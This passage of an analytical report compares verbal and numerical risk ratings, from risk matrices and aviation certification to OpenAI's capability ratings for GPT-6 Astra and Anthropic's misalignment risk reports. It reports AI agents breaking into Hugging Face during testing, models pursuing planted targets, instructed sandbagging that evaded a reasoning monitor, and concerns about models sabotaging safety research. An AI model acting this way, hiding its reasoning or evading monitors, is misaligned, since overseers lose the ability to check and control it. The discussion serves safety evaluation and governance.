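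The Brier score is also poorly suited to forecasts of rare disasters. If a disaster happens, someone who gave it a 1 in 100 chance scores 0.98 and someone who gave it a 1 in 100,000 chance scores almost exactly 1. If it doesn't happen, both score close to zero. A logarithmic score, which Friedman and colleagues used as a check, takes the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. After a disaster, the two forecasters would score about −4.6 and −11.5, where higher is better. The logarithmic score is therefore better for holding people to their estimates of rare accidents.

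### Risk matrices

Many organisations besides NASA use risk matrices, which are grids of likelihood and severity bands with a rating, such as "low" or "high", in each cell. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives several ways to define the bands. A likelihood band may be only a word, such as "remote", or a range, such as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year on one site.

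Number ranges make a matrix clearer, but they don't make its rankings reliable. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of the method and found that it can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) includes an example of his with two leaks:

- One ounce escapes five times an hour. The matrix rating is "medium".
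- Ten pounds escape once a week. The matrix rating is "high".

A week has 168 hours, so the first leak releases 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week. The second releases less than a fifth as much, yet a manager who worked down the list of ratings would repair it first. The ratings depend only on which bands a risk falls into, and the bands are too wide to show that the first leak happens 840 times as often as the second.

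This kind of error becomes more common when the severe risks are also the rare ones. A matrix can then do worse than a random ranking, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains in its account of Cox's proof. For example, suppose that probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and that each is split at 0.5 into a "low" and a "high" band. A risk that is low on both gets a "low" rating, and a risk that is low on one and high on the other gets a "medium". Suppose also that rarer risks are more severe, with each risk's probability and severity adding up to 0.75.

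A risk with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 has an expected harm of 0.14 and is rated "low". A risk with a probability of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 has an expected harm of only 0.065 but is rated "medium". In both cases, probability and severity add up to 0.75. The matrix reverses the order of every pair of "low" and "medium" risks with that sum, because the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are close together, and in this matrix those numbers both fall in the low bands. A manager who used the ratings to pick the larger risk from such a pair would always be wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

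Real risks don't line up this neatly, so most matrices will do better than that. Cox also assumes that expected harm is the right standard, and Paté-Cornell's objection to that standard applies here. Ten pounds of a toxic liquid released at once could kill someone who would survive a steady drip, so a manager might reasonably rank the large leak first. But someone who reads only "medium" and "high" can't tell whether the ranking was deliberate or resulted from where the bands happen to fall.

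Designers can improve a matrix to some extent. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a version, used in the British government's 2020 National Risk Register, with cells that grow as the risk increases. In a test of which of several risks was numerically worse, members of the public who used this version got 11 of 18 questions right. If each question offered two risks, guessing would have got nine right on average.

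### "Extremely improbable" in aircraft certification

Aviation regulators tie probability words to numbers more strictly than intelligence agencies or the climate panel do. American rules for airliners require that a catastrophic failure of the aircraft's systems be "extremely improbable". The FAA's compliance guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines each term on its probability scale both in words and as a probability per flight hour.

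| Effect of the failure | How rare it must be | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Major, such as a significant loss of safety margin | Remote | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous, such as death or serious injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 10 million |
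| Catastrophic, with two or more deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

In aviation, an extremely improbable failure is one that nobody expects to happen in the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type. This roughly matches the numerical definition of 1 in a billion per flight hour. If a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies for 50,000 hours, the fleet flies 50 million hours, and the chance that a particular failure ever happens is about 5%.

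According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, regulators derived the figure of 1 in a billion from accident rates in the 1970s. Airliners then had about four accidents per million flight hours, and regulators attributed a tenth of these, or four per 10 million hours, to the aircraft's systems. They set a target of fewer than one per 10 million hours. They assumed that about 100 different failures could cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft, and divided the target equally among them. Each failure could therefore have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per hour.

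The division by 100 is easy to forget. In the imaginary fleet above, each of the 100 failures would probably never happen, but if all of them were right at the limit, together they would cause about five fatal accidents. "Extremely improbable" describes a single kind of failure, and a passenger who applied it to the whole aircraft would underestimate the danger a hundredfold.

A manufacturer can't fly enough hours to prove such a low probability. To support 1 in a billion per hour with 95% confidence, it would need about 3 billion hours without the failure, or the lifetimes of 60 such fleets. Engineers have to calculate the probability instead, and such calculations produced some very optimistic figures for the shuttle. The FAA therefore doesn't accept a result below 1 in a billion as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen. With narrow exceptions, it also refuses to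 call a catastrophe extremely improbable if one broken part could cause it, whatever the calculated probability. The agency considers it infeasible to put probabilities on mistakes by crews and mechanics, so analysts have to deal with those in other ways.

Under a rule like this, the record of earlier booster failures would have ruled out NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000. An outsider who reads "extremely improbable" in a certification document can look up the event, unit and limit it refers to, and can point to an incident that contradicts the rating. Readers can do neither when an AI developer rates a risk as "low" without publishing a range.

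The aviation scale works partly because thousands of similar aircraft make similar flights and engineers can test most parts on the ground. The scale also excludes sabotage. No comparable record exists for most of the harms that worry AI developers.

### Reasons to prefer words

Most people prefer to express uncertainty in words. Budescu attributes this to the feeling that words are more natural and that exact numbers imply false precision. But many people would rather receive estimates as numbers, a mismatch that psychologists call the preference paradox. Kent's reader at the State Department asked for odds, and Kennedy resented not having been told the odds more clearly. An organisation that lets writers choose the format will therefore tend to produce documents that suit writers better than readers.

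The worry about false precision has some basis. The US National Intelligence Council explained in 2007 that it used words because numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Kent, who wanted numbers, had seen the danger himself. His superiors once insisted on tables showing how a foreign power might divide a future stock of nuclear material among weapons that didn't yet exist. The analysts had almost no evidence, so they wrote a long warning and printed a shorter one in red across the tables, in case someone separated the numbers from the text.

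The 2009 climate experiment measured the effect more directly. The researchers showed one group the panel's own ranges and another group narrower ones, without giving the second group any more evidence about the climate. For "very likely", the gap between the lowest and highest values that readers thought the authors might have meant was 23 percentage points in the first group and 11 in the second. An author who prints a narrow range without good grounds can therefore expect readers to share that unjustified confidence. The participants were volunteers judging what a text meant, and officials with a decision to make might be more sceptical.

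Budescu and colleagues suggest that authors adjust the numerical range beside a probability word to fit the evidence, which is more an argument for honest ranges than for words. One statement might be "likely (66%–85%)" and another "likely (80%–90%)", which would show readers that the authors were surer of the second.

Some critics doubt that the numbers have a clear meaning. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that the climate panel calculates some likelihoods with Bayesian statistics and others with frequentist methods, which treat a probability as how often something would happen in repeated trials. He concludes that a term such as "very likely" expresses only how well the evidence fits a hypothesis by some scoring method. If he is right, two statements that share the range "above 90%" may not deserve the same confidence.

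Cox, a critic of risk matrices, has also criticised some uses of numbers. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods designed for machines are generally unjustified for terrorism, because terrorists can study their options and change their plans. Unlike a valve, a terrorist could read a risk analysis and attack a target it rated as secure. NASA recognises the same difficulty in its risk rule, but notes that it can affect words as well as numbers.

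Verbal terms can also help climate scientists publish together when they give quite different probabilities for the same event. Budescu and colleagues describe the terms as a way to bridge such disagreements, but suspect that readers' interpretations often vary more than the scientists' opinions did.

Officials can still record a disagreement in words. In a January 2017 report on Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election, the CIA and the FBI expressed "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency expressed only "moderate confidence". In intelligence reports, "confidence" officially describes the quality of the evidence, but Friedman and colleagues note that many analysts use it as though it meant probability. Readers could therefore see that the agencies disagreed, but couldn't tell whether the National Security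 Agency thought the claim was less likely or the evidence was thinner.

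## OpenAI's capability ratings from the 2023 scorecard to GPT-6 Astra

Like aviation regulators, OpenAI defines its rating words in writing, but it defines them by what a model can do rather than by how rare a failure must be. The ratings are part of its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary set of rules for AI abilities that could lead to catastrophe. In September 2026, OpenAI gave its top rating, Critical, to a model for the first time, and it released that model, GPT-6 Astra, two days later. OpenAI had changed both the definition of Critical and the rules attached to it since 2023, so readers need to know what the rating meant in 2026 to judge that decision.

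### The four-level scorecard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out four levels, from low to critical, in each of four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act without human direction. OpenAI called them risk levels, but nearly every definition began with what the model could do. In the weapons category, a model counted as medium risk if it gave experts meaningful extra help in making a known weapon, and as high risk if it let anyone with basic training make one. The company admitted that its thresholds from medium upwards were speculative.

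OpenAI planned to score each model twice. The pre-mitigation score would come from tests of the most dangerous versions its staff could produce, including ones trained for misuse. The post-mitigation score would come from the same tests, run with the model's safeguards in place. OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. A model that scored critical before safeguards could therefore be released if the safeguards lowered its score by two levels, to medium.

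The second score could make a model look safer than it was. If a model can answer 80% of the questions in a weapons test and OpenAI trains it to refuse 99% of them, its score falls below 1%. The model still has the knowledge, though, and a user who finds a new way around the refusals can get it. OpenAI meant to test the safeguarded model under the worst known conditions, but it couldn't test methods that nobody had discovered yet.

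### The 2025 revision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the second score, and the company called rerunning capability tests on a safeguarded model "flawed". The framework kept High and Critical as thresholds. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of areas for further research.

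OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels because its staff made no decisions based on them. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review on the forum LessWrong, describes the change as a loss because the lower levels helped people compare models and judge how dangerous each step was. OpenAI's reason is sound for its own decisions, but outsiders lost a way to notice that a model had moved partway towards High.

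OpenAI replaced the second score with a judgment of whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the clearer structure but objects that the sections on safeguards mostly state no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI does tell its staff to choose a measure for each safeguard and a level of effectiveness it must reach. Those levels could answer the objection, but the framework gives only examples of what to measure, such as the time taken to fix a known weakness.

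OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer version of its 2025 Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and European law, and called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach. The companion document warns that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. In August, Axios reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards at each stage from research to public release, but is not a new version of the framework. OpenAI therefore judged Astra by the 2025 version, where it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

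### From test scores to a decision

Under the 2025 rules, a rating begins with automated tests. Many have an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which can decide that the model has reached one of those levels, decide that it hasn't, or ask for more evidence from experts. The group uses "holistic judgment", so the indicative thresholds inform the rating but don't determine it.

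If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the ways it could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The advisory group then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. They can do so without the group. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

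The public can see the early steps much better than the later ones, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates.

| Step | What OpenAI published for Astra |
|---|---|
| Tests | Scores in all three areas, with pass marks for the biology tests |
| Expert judgement | Summaries of trials by its own staff and by outside testers |
| Capability rating | The rating, with the written criteria |
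| Safeguards and remaining risk | A summary of the internal report, with no estimate of the remaining risk |
| Advisory group's recommendation | A mention that the group made one, without its reasoning or any dissent |
| Leadership's decision | The conclusion that the safeguards are sufficient |

It is also unclear who prepared the internal reports. OpenAI's 2023 rules assigned the testing to a dedicated Preparedness team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

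Astra's biology rating depended on judgement as well as test scores. OpenAI rated the model High because it beat the pass mark on three of four tests. One of the three was a set of 60 multiple-choice questions with a pass mark of 80%. Astra answered 63% correctly, but OpenAI counted refusals as correct, on the assumption that the model might know the answers it withholds, which raised the score to 90%. Without that rule, Astra would have passed two of the four tests. OpenAI also thinks that two of the three tests Astra passed may be too easy to distinguish between strong models. It called the High rating precautionary and said that laboratory studies might change it.

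### The August warning and the September designation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but the incident made its hacking ability a more pressing concern. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity.

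A model reaches that threshold if it can find and build working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw that its maker doesn't yet know about, and a hardened system is one with strong defences.

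The framework has no rating for "possibly Critical", but OpenAI acted on the possibility. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, says the company was also holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It had already paused such training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, reports that the large run restarted on 28 August and formally rates Astra as Critical.

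The evidence came from tests and expert trials. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. The company built another test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff then asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system without expert advice. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours and the browser in 29. Experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to break into the official release.

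Irregular, an outside security company, found a similar improvement. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Critical was the more sensible rating for Astra, although the evidence could also be used to argue for High. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, and OpenAI doesn't explain how many would be enough. But OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and an undeserved High could have left a dangerous model with too little protection. That would have been worse than the time and money the company would have lost to an undeserved Critical.

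### What "critical" required in 2023 and in 2026

OpenAI used the word "critical" under both sets of rules, but with different consequences.

| | 2023 rules | 2025 rules, which applied to Astra |
|---|---|---|
| What the rating describes | The model before safeguards or after them | The model's capability, whatever the safeguards |
| First cybersecurity condition | Exploits "across all software projects" | Exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
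| Further development | Only if safeguards lower the score to high or below | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Release | Only if safeguards lower the score to medium or below | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the test results | Outside tests when OpenAI thinks they are warranted and feasible |

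The change from "all" to "many" made the first condition easier to meet. Astra's attack on the browser fits the 2023 definition of high, which covered valuable exploits against hardened targets without human help. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that Astra can break into all software, so it would have been rated critical in 2023 only if it met the second condition. The wording of that condition hasn't changed, but OpenAI's short explanations of Astra's rating paraphrase the first condition.

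The rules for release are harder to compare because they treat safeguards differently. Releasing a model rated Critical after safeguards would have clearly violated the 2023 rules. Under the 2025 rules, safeguards never change the rating, so Astra remained Critical however well OpenAI protected it.

OpenAI published no 2023-style score for Astra with its safeguards on, but one comparison in the system card comes close. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration exploit with the standard safeguards, and 92% with the looser settings that OpenAI offers to approved defenders. Astra might therefore have scored medium or lower for the general public, and the 2023 rules counted limiting access to trusted users as a possible safeguard. However, these requests tested whether defenders could do useful work, so the results are weak evidence about attackers who disguise their aims.

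It is also difficult to tell whether OpenAI kept its commitment on development. The 2025 rules call for a halt until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but they give examples of safeguards only for High. On 1 September, four days after it restarted the large training run, OpenAI stated publicly that Critical safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from exploiting Astra's abilities, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. A reader can't measure these goals. OpenAI may have had a more exact internal standard before the restart.

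The 2023 document includes a hypothetical case much like Astra's, in which staff forecast that a model will become critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops training the model until safeguards are ready, and independent auditors confirm that they work. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on Astra and continued the work that met its new security rules.

Someone who compares ratings from different years therefore needs to know which version of the rules applied, whether the rating came before or after safeguards, which condition the model met and what the rating required OpenAI to do. OpenAI may relax those requirements without changing the rating if another developer releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than that developer and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It announced no such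 change on 1 September.

### Test frequencies and the chance of harm

The Astra documents contain many percentages that could be mistaken for failure probabilities. In OpenAI's tests, for example, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, while Sol refused 59%. The share that got through fell from 41% with Sol to 8.5% with Astra, which is good evidence that Astra is harder to trick. But OpenAI collects such requests because they are difficult, and it runs other filters alongside the model, so 8.5% is not the share of real attackers who succeed.

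OpenAI also tested whether a model would repeat the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in. It gave the models very hard hacking tasks and placed a tempting target in the surrounding system. Sol went for the target in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The announcement doesn't give the number of tests. If there were 100, a model that misbehaved 1% of the time would still have had a 37% chance of passing them all. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that an absence of failures in its alignment tests did not establish reliability in other settings.

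None of these frequencies measures how many people will attempt a major attack or succeed in one. OpenAI describes the events it fears, including the disruption of critical infrastructure and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars, but its public summary gives no probability for any of them.

### Disputes that the rating reveals and hides

OpenAI's ratings do well on the disagreement test when the dispute is about a threshold. Someone who thinks Astra fell short of "many" hardened systems would have rated it High, and readers could see the difference and check both ratings against the evidence. The same is true of AI self-improvement, where OpenAI rated Astra below High. A model reaches High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs that had taken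 experienced researchers hours or days, and a reader could reasonably argue that this comes close to High.

A rating does not show disagreement between reviewers who choose the same level. Critical covers both a model that barely qualifies and one that could break into almost anything. Reviewers can also agree on the rating but disagree about the safeguards. For example, two members of the advisory group might both rate Astra as Critical, expect 50 serious attempts at a major attack each year, and think that one in 50 of the attempts that beat the safeguards would cause severe harm. If one believes that the safeguards fail against one attempt in 10 and the other believes one in 1,000, the first should expect severe harm about once in 10 years and the second about once in 1,000 years.

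If both members consider their own figures acceptable, they can both recommend release on the grounds that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If the first member objects, the rating stays the same and the public may never learn of the objection. OpenAI says only that its internal report informed the group's recommendation and the leadership's decision.

An outsider auditing the release can learn what OpenAI thought Astra could do, which criteria it used and much of the evidence. The system card also has a dated list of corrections made since the release. But the outsider can't find out how much risk OpenAI accepted. Its 2025 rules define severe harm and require an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, which OpenAI has not published. Anthropic does publish a rating of the remaining risk, though it also uses words instead of numbers.

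Evidence can more easily show that a capability rating is too low than that it is too high. If Astra helped a novice through every step of making a known weapon, that would support its High rating in biology, and if it designed a dangerous new pathogen, that would show it should have been rated Critical. Failure on a test is weaker evidence, because the testers may not have found the right approach or the model may have held back. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with almost all of Sol's. The company concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra covertly underperforming.

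OpenAI had instructed the model to underperform, so the result doesn't show that Astra would do so unprompted. The result still weakens the case for the ratings that depend on poor scores, namely below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement. The Critical rating in cybersecurity is less vulnerable to this problem, since a model can't fake breaking into a browser. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, lists OpenAI's reduced ability to monitor Astra among the most important facts about the release.

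The judgement that the safeguards are sufficient is harder to refute than the rating. The Hugging Face break-in revealed weaknesses in how OpenAI contained models during testing, but it didn't contradict any capability rating, because the ratings don't predict how often a model will escape. If Astra's safeguards failed once, OpenAI could reasonably reply that it had never promised zero failures, and without a stated failure rate, nobody can tell how many failures would show that the safeguards were insufficient.

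### The case for rating capabilities

The main advantage of a capability threshold is that a company can act on it before anything goes wrong. OpenAI tightened its controls on the day it announced that Astra might be Critical, more than three weeks before the formal rating. It estimated that monitoring alone took about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used. If staff had first had to agree on the yearly probability of a catastrophic cyberattack, they might not have reached agreement by September.

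Outsiders can also test a capability directly. Irregular gave Astra its own challenges and reported a result that complicated OpenAI's case. But no experiment can show how many criminals will try to misuse a model next year, and NASA advises leaving the frequency of deliberate attacks out of an estimate for the same reason.

These arguments are strong when OpenAI is deciding whether to add safeguards, but weaker when it is deciding whether to release, because nobody can judge safeguards good enough without some view of who will attack them and how often they will fail. OpenAI accepts this in its 2025 rules, where it promises to evaluate "the likelihood that severe harms could actually occur" once the safeguards are in place. Some researchers would go further and derive the capability thresholds from an acceptable level of risk. OpenAI could keep its current thresholds and publish its estimate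 of the likelihood of severe harm with each release decision, even if that estimate is a wide range.

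## Anthropic's risk reports and the change from "very low" to "low"

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic publishes ratings of the risk that remains after safeguards. One rating covers the risk that AI models, acting on their own, make a later catastrophe much more likely, for instance by corrupting research on AI safety. Anthropic assesses deliberate misuse by people separately.

| Date | Document | Main models assessed | Rating |
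|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report | Claude Opus 4 | "Very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 2026 | Sabotage report and first company-wide risk report | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Alignment risk update | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June 2026 | System card | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "Very low", although the summary gave "low" for 16 days |
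| August 2026 | Company-wide risk report | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | "Low" |
| September 2026 | System card | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | "Low" |

Anthropic does not seem to have given "very low" or "low" a numerical range in any of these documents. In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) explained that its staff did not understand the possible routes to harm well enough to reach "a consensus on a precise probabilistic estimate of risk". This is a good reason not to publish a single figure, but a weaker reason not to list the staff's separate estimates, which would need no consensus and would show readers how much the staff disagreed.

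Anthropic also used the words loosely. In the February report, it rated three of four threats as some version of "very low" and then concluded that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models". "Low" was a general description there that included "very low", but by August it was a separate, higher rating.

Anthropic also changed which harms the rating covers. In February, it included harm from innocent mistakes a model makes in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), from April, leaves out "honest mistakes". The August report does too, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Leaving out a cause of harm should lower a rating, if it has any effect, so the change from "very low" to "low" may understate how much Anthropic's estimate rose for the remaining causes.

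### Numbers in the February report

In the February report, Anthropic was most concerned about sabotage that would cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, and a footnote gives an increase of 50% or more as an example. This increase is proportional, so it would raise a likelihood of 2% to at least 3%, and one of 0.1% to at least 0.15%. The absolute increase therefore depends on the starting likelihood, which Anthropic doesn't seem to give.

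Investigators can see that a shuttle has broken up, but nobody could observe this event directly. A model could spoil a safety experiment and raise the likelihood of a catastrophe from 2% to 3% without anyone being able to measure the difference. The rating is therefore hard to check against experience, as a number in place of "very low" would be.

Anthropic also thought that a model doing poor work on purpose was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard, because people still took part in every critical stage of safety research. Outsiders can dispute this estimate, and Anthropic's staff could check it by comparing how long similar projects take with and without the model.

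The overall ratings are harder to interpret. Anthropic promised to assess both its own added risk and the industry-wide risk for each threat, but the summary table has one rating per threat. If ten developers each imposed an independent risk of 1 in 1,000, the industry-wide risk would be about 1 in 100. A reader can't tell whether "very low but not negligible" describes Anthropic's added risk, the industry-wide risk or both.

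Anthropic also listed eight pathways by which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and rated each reason for reassurance as "strong", "moderate" or "weak". The model's apparent lack of dangerous goals was a strong reason for three pathways and a moderate one for the other five. Monitoring was a moderate reason for five pathways and a weak one for three. The summary table showed which pathway Anthropic considered least protected, because it listed only a moderate reason and a weak one for it.

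These words do not show how the reasons combine into "very low". Suppose one reader takes "moderate" to mean that a safeguard stops half of all attempts, and another takes it to mean nine in ten. Two independent moderate safeguards would then let through a quarter of attempts on the first reading and 1 in 100 on the second. The readers' estimates of the remaining risk would differ by a factor of 25, although both accept every word in the table.

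### Reviews of the argument and the rating

Anthropic asked METR and its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for flaws in the company's safety arguments, to review the pilot before publication. In their announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) reported that both groups agreed with the assessed level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and his co-authors rejected some of the criticisms and chose to publish before settling every dispute.

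In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR graded 16 claims separately on their reasoning, their evidence and how far it agreed with them. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. On the central claim, that Opus 4 contributed very little to catastrophic risk, METR found significant problems with both the reasoning and the evidence, but none serious enough to change the conclusion. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, three significant and nine minor issues remained.

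METR's main disagreement was with Anthropic's argument that monitors reading Opus 4's written reasoning would notice dangerous plans because the model couldn't reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that some misaligned reasoning might be "instinctual", simple enough for the model to act on without writing anything down. This possibility slightly lowered METR's confidence in the rating, but METR still considered such reasoning unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

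Even METR did not always distinguish between "low" and "very low". In its summary, it called the risk of catastrophic sabotage "low", but in a later passage it agreed that the risk from use inside Anthropic was "very low". Nobody had much reason to care about the difference in 2025, but it made headlines ten months later.

In March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, one of the 11 February version and one of a revision it received on 3 March, with an appendix on how the two reviews differ. Readers can therefore see how METR's view changed as Anthropic revised its case, which they could not do if only the final rating were public.

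METR was much more critical in May, when it reviewed the part of the February report about automated research. The danger is that AI models speed up science, especially AI research, faster than people can adapt to the results. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low", partly on the basis of an internal survey about the use of Opus 4.6. METR objected that the survey had too few participants, answer options that were too coarse and poorly framed questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

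METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating from the report alone. But it accepted the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a whole field of research.

The "very low" rating turned out to be defensible, but a reader in February could not reliably tell that from the evidence Anthropic had given. The rating also stayed the same after METR's criticism, so anyone who followed only the ratings would have missed a serious flaw in Anthropic's reasoning. METR's agreement covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and by May Anthropic had already introduced a much stronger model.

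### The April update and Greenblatt's percentages

That stronger model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a small group of customers in April. Anthropic considered it the best-aligned model it had released, but also far more capable than Opus 4.6 and more likely to work without supervision. The company had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

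Readers can tell from the comparison that the rated risk rose, but not by how much. If "very low" covered everything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the risk could have grown almost a hundredfold without leaving the category. According to the update, Anthropic reached its rating by first assessing how likely the model was to attempt something harmful, and then how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. If both estimates had been numerical, they could have been multiplied to estimate the overall risk.

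A critique from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the evidence for the first part. Anthropic had argued that its tests would probably have detected a model that consistently pursued dangerous goals. The critique questioned how reliable the tests were, but its author did not consider their reliability critical yet, because models at this level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe even before any testing. If that is right, the rating depended mostly on general expectations about such models, and Anthropic might have written "very low" even if its tests had provided little evidence.

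Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, objected to a different passage. Anthropic had written that it saw an achievable path, which Greenblatt took to mean a path to keeping the risk low as AI advanced. He did not think any company had such a path if AI progressed as fast as Anthropic expected. He defined "achievable" as more than 10% likely, and "low" as meaning that a reasonable evaluator, judging in advance, would put the total existential risk imposed by Anthropic below 2%.

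Readers can tell from these numbers that Greenblatt thought Anthropic would probably avoid causing an existential catastrophe, which is compatible with a risk far above 2%. His figures cover the risk over the years in which Anthropic hoped to build much more powerful AI, so they don't contradict a "very low" rating for Mythos Preview. Someone who considered 5% low could accept his forecast and still describe the path differently.

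Anthropic replied that it had meant only a path to fixing the specific failures it had found in Mythos Preview. On 10 April, three days after publishing the update, it changed the text to make this clear. The dispute had come largely from unclear scope. Greenblatt's percentages could not have shown what Anthropic meant, but they left little doubt about which claim he was rejecting, so Anthropic could answer him more easily.

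### The June correction

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, dated 9 June 2026, originally contained two different ratings of the risk from misalignment. Anthropic wrote in the summary that its assessment "remains that risk is low", but rated the risk "very low" in the detailed section. It corrected the summary on 25 June and recorded the change in the changelog at the front of the card (*System Card*, 2026).

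Before the correction, someone who read only the summary could have interpreted "low" in three ways. The risk could have gone up a step since April, when Anthropic had called it "very low, but higher than for previous models". "Low" could also have been shorthand for "very low", as it was at the end of the February summary, because "remains" implied that nothing had changed. Or the word could have been a mistake, which it was. To find out, the reader had to compare the summary with a section about 50 pages later.

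Anthropic could have made the same mistake just as easily with numbers, by writing "1 in 1,000" in the summary and "1 in 10,000" in the body. But readers would have known that the figures differed by a factor of ten, and they would have had no reason to take one as shorthand for the other.

The changelog was useful because the rating did change two months later. Without it, a researcher who compared a saved copy of the June summary with the August report would have found "low" in both and concluded that the rating had not changed. Someone with two undated copies of the card might have suspected Anthropic of quietly softening its assessment after the release.

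The rating for risk from automated AI research raises a similar question. In February it was "very low". In September, Anthropic wrote in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it continued to assess this risk as "low". A reader comparing only these two documents can't tell whether the assessment changed in between or whether Anthropic was again using "low" in its general sense.

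### The reason for the August change

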